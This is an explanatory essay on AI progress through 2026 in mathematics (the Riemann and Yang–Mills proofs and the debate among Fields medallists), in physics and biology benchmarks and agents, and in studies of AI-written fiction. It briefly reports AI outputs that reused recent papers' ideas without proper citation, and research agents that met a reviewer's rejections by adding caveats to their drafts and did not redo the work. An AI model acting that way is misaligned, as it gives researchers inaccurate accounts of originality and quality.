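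Mint also reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone". He thought ten people like Balaban would have finished this part of the problem by the 1990s, which suggests that it mainly lacked people willing to carry out a very complicated programme. He knows of no similar groundwork for the mass gap and guessed that a solution is "pretty far off".

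### The Riemann hypothesis

The primes thin out as numbers grow, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of its error to the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, it is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

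If the hypothesis is true, the formula's count of the primes below 10¹⁶ is wrong by at most about 150 million, out of about 279 trillion. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. That would have been a great advance, but it permits an error on the order of 100 trillion. A proof of the full hypothesis made it obsolete in less than seven weeks.

Alpöge announced that proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result for a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used derivatives, a technique from calculus. A polynomial such as x³ has a derivative, 3x², but a whole number such as 7 has no useful equivalent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced derivatives with a chain of mathematical transformations,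 and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested a length of the square root of X, where X is a quantity in the argument.

By this account, Alpöge chose the problem, the analogy and the substitute, and Claude supplied crucial later steps. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He said he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Only Alpöge has described how the work went, so outsiders can't easily judge how much each contributed.

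The day after the announcement, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a human-written statement of the hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it. This largely answers the worry that Claude had proved a different statement. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves the generalised one, which concerns a family of functions like the zeta function.

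A bug in Lean could in principle let a false proof through, so the organisations ran several checkers. Some were third-party programs written in other languages, and so unlikely to share the bug. Mint (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Before running the checks, the organisations converted the code to an inert form so that nothing malicious in it could interfere.

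No person could read all 17 million lines of code in the Riemann proof. People once spent about 20 work-years writing the 500,000 lines that verified a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September, Anthropic said Claude had translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. But long code doesn't necessarily mean a long argument. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length.

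The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) requires publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". By early December 2026 no journal had published a readable version of the proof, so an award before December 2028 looks impossible unless the institute changes its rules.

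The proof came much earlier than most people expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035. In October, Tao had suggested that people and AI might be able to prove it by 2050. A proof the following month is consistent with that, but he probably didn't expect one so soon.

### What the medallists objected to

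On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on AI and mathematics. They included Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding, and that AI companies were treating the tool as the goal. By October three more medallists and over 8,000 other people had signed.

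Tao developed the argument in a lecture called "Math 2.0" at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help mathematicians to explore but are not the destination. People who fail to solve a problem, or solve only part of it, often learn more from the attempt than from the answer. If a machine finds the answer too soon, people may never try other approaches. He concluded that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics.

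Timothy Gowers, also a medallist, publicly declined to sign. Proofs and Prompts published replies from two other mathematicians in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that understanding can come after a proof. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one person to absorb. He thought people could interpret machine proofs collectively in the same way.

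The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Perhaps no single person understands the whole classification, but people wrote its parts and could explain them to one another. There may be parts of the Riemann proof that nobody can explain yet.

Nguyen also compared solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, a skill that once won prizes but is now unnecessary because of satellite navigation. Sailors wanted to know where they were, so a device that gave their position was enough. The medallists would say that mathematicians want something else, so the two sides disagree about values.

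M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found the declaration naive. He wrote that companies were never likely to share mathematicians' aims, and that universities had themselves spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published. He also questioned the assumption that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest of mathematics.

Doğan's last point is factual, but much of the dispute is about what mathematics is for. Whether or not AI learns to explain its proofs well, the medallists could still object that students need problems to struggle with, and Nguyen could still value true theorems that nobody understands. The autumn's results provide some evidence on a separate question, whether AI systems can do open-ended research.

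### Questions, concepts and explanations

People chose the questions in every major case. OpenAI's staff picked the Millennium Problems after hearing a rumour, and they posed the 4,000 problems behind the October release. Alpöge had said after graduating from Harvard in 2014 that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody reports having asked the systems to choose problems, so these cases don't show whether they could. Some researchers evidently think this ability still needs work. An alliance of eight Chinese institutions, launched on 11 October, plans to build AI models specifically for generating conjectures, according to The Indian Express.

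It is less clear whether the systems form new concepts. Much of the evidence suggests that they extend and combine existing ones. The Yang–Mills proof develops Balaban's programme, and the central analogy in the Riemann proof came from Alpöge. Experts who read OpenAI's ten results from August told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although the company had claimed a decade without progress.

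But most human research also extends existing ideas, and the more original parts may be ones nobody has read yet. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science said that OpenAI's model had already "solved entire research programmes". If he is right, the manuscripts may well contain concepts that other mathematicians will want to use. Martin Hairer, a medallist who signed the declaration and sits on the advisory group, thinks a problem's importance depends on the research it opens up. By that standard, nobody could judge the October release within weeks.

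The evidence on explanation is clearer, and most of it suggests that AI models explain their proofs poorly. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof did not claim to understand it fully. Alpöge released no written proof because he thought the machine's draft would be unreadable, and he intends to write a proper one himself. A person edited OpenAI's manuscript about the zeros of the zeta function to make it easier to read. OpenAI asked human experts to write the explanations of its results in computer science and physics, even though its model had just proved the theorems.

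OpenAI had other reasons to involve people. Mathematicians had complained that companies were pushing them aside, and the experts will receive the academic credit for what they write. The companies may also have put far more effort into training models to find proofs than to explain them. If so, the explanations could improve quickly. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

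For now, people still have to do most of this work. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said he normally reads a paper line by line to decide whether he believes it, and by the end he should understand why the theorem is true. For the Riemann hypothesis, he said, he has a computer result that it is true but hasn't yet started to understand why.

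## 2020–2026: science and long-form writing over the same years

In November 2020, six months after GPT-3 appeared, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy on a major problem in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 was competing in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, in which contestants predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

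AlphaFold 2 did not need human language or general reasoning to predict protein shapes. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known shapes, and for each new protein it also used the amino acid sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids far apart in the sequence tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one then requires a matching change in the other.

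AlphaFold 2 couldn't choose a question or explain an answer, and it depended on conditions that are rare in science. Biologists had spent about 50 years building a public database of protein shapes, and a program could measure exactly how far each prediction was from the truth. Someone who had forecast in 2010 that science would come first could point to AlphaFold 2 as a success, but it is little evidence of when machines would do the rest of science.

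### From exam questions to research projects

Language models were first tested on science with exam questions, as Aristo had been with school questions. People with PhDs wrote GPQA's multiple-choice questions so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. On the hardest 198, called GPQA Diamond, skilled people from other fields get only 34% right even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in November 2023, compared with 70% for experts and 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

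Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built a harder test in two halves. The Olympiad half has short answers that a program can check. One physics problem is to find the point on the far side of the larger of two orbiting bodies where a small third mass could stay in place. The Research half has longer questions of the kind that might come up during a PhD and take at least three to five hours. One is about how replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule changes its properties. Scientists wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each Research question, and an answer needs seven points to pass.

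GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad half and 25% on the Research half, where it did no better than the older GPT-5. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the question writers threw out or rewrote questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, and another AI model marked the answers. The Research half is easier than actual research in one respect, since somebody has already chosen the question and knows what a good answer contains.

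Low scores can rise quickly, as they did on CritPt, a physics test. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes its 71 challenges, which more than 50 physicists wrote from their own unpublished work and which resemble small projects for a beginning researcher. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail at complex physics tasks* reported that the best model got 9.1% right. A year later, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on the original version, with 35.7%.

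By then, however, specialists had solved 56 of the challenges for themselves and found errors in 21. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averages 87.5% on the corrected set, compared with 32.3% on the original. Faulty questions can't explain the whole difference. If the model had solved 87.5% of the 35 sound challenges and failed all the others, it would still have scored about 44% on the original. The automatic grader may also have rejected right answers, which the specialists had no way to count, and the two tests may have run under different conditions. The same team looked at 250 answers that six physics tests had marked wrong, and found only 12 real errors in physics, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

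*TheoPhysEval* (2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day. The physicists who collected them thought at first that GPT-6 Astra had solved almost 90%. When they showed it their own solutions to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in them. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports a final score of 49 out of 50, at less than $3 per correct answer. One of the faulty solutions was by Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin. He now has the model check one of his old papers every day, and it has comments on nearly all of them.

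According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), no other model solved the one problem of the 50 that Astra missed. It required recovering a differential equation from a curve, and its wording was ambiguous. Turning off web access made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature. Yet the physicists felt they had to explain why no AI agent had led a breakthrough in their field.

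One reason may be that every problem came with a definite question and a checkable answer. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), by contrast, 42 physicists set 56 whole projects, in which an agent has to read the literature, plan the work, run the calculations or experiments and write a paper. The best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. The physicists who read the agents' logs mostly blamed the failures on careless reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and seldom on a lack of knowledge. So in the autumn of 2026 the best models could do almost any well-posed calculation in theoretical physics that takes an expert a day, but they usually failed at whole projects.

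### Two rejected papers

The same thing happened in AI research, where experiments run on computers and often take only hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one question from each of two unpublished papers. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt and how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike the data it can handle. They gave each question to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

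The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Their first ideas were good too, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents dropped ideas after small, weak tests. One planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer rejected every draft it saw, often for the reasons the human graders later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead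 of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also admit that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Their rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways, though it spent all its money in just over two days. Newer models may do better. The test is still informative because the agents had fast experiments and a nearly unlimited supply of published AI papers, yet lacked the judgment to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea.

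### A pattern next to an enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and produced a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, has repeats of this kind, so the company suspected it had found another possible editing tool.

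Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier, but hadn't published it. The team had also used Claude for years and shared key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work, and that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself.

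If Anthropic is right, Claude took a day to find what specialists had found by themselves, which would be impressive but not a new discovery. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude may have partly remembered the answer. In either case, nobody has shown what the system does. Anthropic has so far announced a pattern and a guess, and a discovery beyond what the experts had found would need an explanation confirmed by experiments. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

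### Waiting for the experiment

Feedback from experiments is expensive and slow, which limits both what an AI system can discover and how fast it can learn to make discoveries. At Yale University, Logan Wright's team has let Claude control laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collect the data. The News International reports that one night of this can replace a week of human work. But at one experiment a night, a thousand attempts would take nearly three years, whereas a program can mark a thousand numerical answers in less than a second.

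The result of an experiment is also harder to interpret than the result of checking a proof in Lean. When an experiment fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, the sample may have been contaminated, or there may have been too little data to see the effect. Someone has to decide which, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study decided badly. A success can also mislead if it was due to chance and other laboratories can't repeat it.

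Theoretical physics needs no laboratory, but it has nothing like Lean's library of checked mathematics. The faulty solutions in CritPt and TheoPhysEval show why this matters, because a model trained on them would have lost points for correct answers. FrontierMath also had many errors, but mathematicians can check a doubtful argument by writing it in Lean, which physicists have only begun to do. AlphaFold 2 avoided delays in checking its answers because laboratories had already done the experiments.

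### Readers choose between excerpts

Judging fiction takes no laboratory, but there is no answer key, so researchers ask readers. The most careful comparison is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models imitated 50 famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of at most 450 words. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. The readers were 28 people with the same training as the writers and 516 general readers with college degrees.

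When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. General readers chose the AI's excerpts for quality between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors, at a median cost of $81 per author for training and generating the text. After this, the trained readers had a 58% probability of choosing the AI's excerpts for quality and a 74% probability of choosing them for closeness to the author's style. For general readers, the probabilities were 70% and 80%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar reversals from what appears to be the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

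The contest suited the model because a network that has just processed everything an author wrote has a large advantage at imitating that author, whereas novelists usually try to sound different from other writers. The excerpts were also too short to need much plot, and both sides received detailed instructions about what should happen. The result is strong evidence that a model can write a page or two of literary prose that trained writers admire, which few people expected in 2019, but weak evidence about whether a model can write something original.

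Judgments of AI writing depend heavily on who is judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with seemingly contradictory results. In one, ordinary readers preferred AI texts to those of leading writers, including Shakespeare. In another, literary experts preferred a professional writer. Prejudice against machines doesn't seem to be the main reason for such differences. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories about the same whether the label named a human author, an AI or nobody, although the study could have missed a small effect.

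Reasoning training greatly improved AI's mathematics but seems to have done much less for its stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by an older or simpler model from the same company. People preferred the reasoning model's story in 55% of their votes. They liked GPT-5's stories better than GPT-4o's, but tended to like those by DeepSeek's reasoning model less than those by its ordinary one. An AI judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, so its verdicts would be a poor reward for training a model to write stories that people like.

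### The same story again

Readers who compare only two excerpts can't tell that a model writes much the same thing every time. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave ten models writing prompts from an internet forum and compared the plots with those of stories people had written for the same kind of prompt. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The leading models' stories tended towards an average plot, close to many individual human stories but without their variety. Telling a model to avoid the obvious or making its word choice more random didn't help much.

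Switching to another company's model doesn't add variety either. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models, and found that answers from different models were far more alike than answers from different people. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), the most popular Chinese models continued novels from their openings and produced very similar plots, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

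Similarity between outputs matters much less in mathematics than in fiction. If ten models find the same proof of a theorem, the theorem is still true and people can use it, but ten nearly identical novels are worth little more than one. A writing model could therefore win most comparisons of single pages and still contribute less to literature than the writers it beat.

### Whole novels

AI models can produce texts as long as a novel. In 2026 the journalist David Corn gave Claude a plot in a few sentences and received fifteen chapters within minutes. In *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, Corn (2026) was pleasantly surprised by the result, though one reader's opinion of one book is limited evidence. The Week's *When bots write books* cites research that found AI text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon. This shows how much people use the tools, not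 how good the books are.

Careful tests of complete books are rare, and *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) calls the subject "significantly underexplored". One reason is how long the reading takes. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgments of pairs of excerpts. If each judgment had instead compared two 100,000-word novels, the reading would have taken about 146,000 hours at 250 words a minute.

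Researchers have therefore used samples. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people judged AI-generated books averaging 49,000 words, but read only five passages from each. They gave high marks for coherence and fluency. The researchers warn that readers may have found it hard to follow such long narratives. Five passages would also seldom reveal continuity errors, such as a character knowing something that nobody has told her. The study did not compare the books with human novels, since its aim was to confirm that the text was reasonable.

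In a 2026 publishing scandal, fourteen publishers bid for a crime novel by Jerry Falade, which sold for over $2 million before his agents withdrew it. According to Substack's *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*, the agents said they could no longer establish how he had written it. Falade denies that AI wrote the book, and nobody has shown that it did. If it did, AI prose can impress experienced editors for the length of a novel, but a book that a person planned and revised wouldn't show what AI can do alone. There is still no acknowledged AI-written bestseller, which researchers in 2016 expected around 2049.

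### Text to imitate, answers to check

Progress may have been uneven because AI first masters tasks for which people have left many examples to imitate, or because it first masters tasks whose results a machine can check. The table compares both explanations against seven tasks from the three fields.

| Task | Examples to imitate | How to check an attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news article | Very many | Ask readers | Passed for human work in 2020 |
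| Novel | Many | Ask readers, who need hours | No acknowledged success by December 2026 |
| Olympiad problem | Fairly few | Compare the answer or check the proof | Gold-medal score in 2025 |
| Famous open problem | No solution to imitate | Lean | Several proofs in 2026 |
| PhD-level science exam | Many textbooks and papers | Compare the answer | Above experts by 2025 |
| Protein shape | About 170,000 known shapes | Compare with the known shape | Near laboratory accuracy in 2020 |
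| New biological mechanism | Many papers on other mechanisms | Experiments | A disputed first step in 2026 |

The supply of examples explains why models could write news articles before they could do long sums, and why more mathematical text helped Minerva so much. It also fits the experiment with the 30 authors, in which extra training on their books changed the trained readers' minds without any automatic check of quality. It doesn't explain the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, because no one had written such a proof and most available texts suggested that the conjecture was true. The model in the 30-author experiment also did not do measurably better with authors who had written more, which is a smaller puzzle.

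Ease of checking explains why mathematics overtook writing once developers began to reward right answers, and why laboratory science is slower. But it does not explain the oldest case in the table. GPT-3 wrote passable articles while still getting nine out of ten five-digit sums wrong, even though such sums are trivial to check and judging an article requires a reader.

People have written plenty of news articles and novels, and only readers can judge either, so neither explanation by itself distinguishes the two. The difference may be partly that models have been trained on far fewer long plots than pages. A novel of 100,000 words contains over 200 excerpts of 450 words but is only one example of how to hold a long plot together. Models may also fail to keep facts consistent over that length. Or perhaps the standard is higher, because a news article only has to pass for ordinary work, while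 a bestseller has to outsell nearly all other books.

Explanations that fit seven cases are easy to find in hindsight. A forecaster in 2019 who considered only the supply of text would have been right about essays, but would have expected good novels long before proofs of open problems. A forecaster who considered only whether answers could be checked would have expected machines to excel at proofs, but also to add reliably before they could write an essay.
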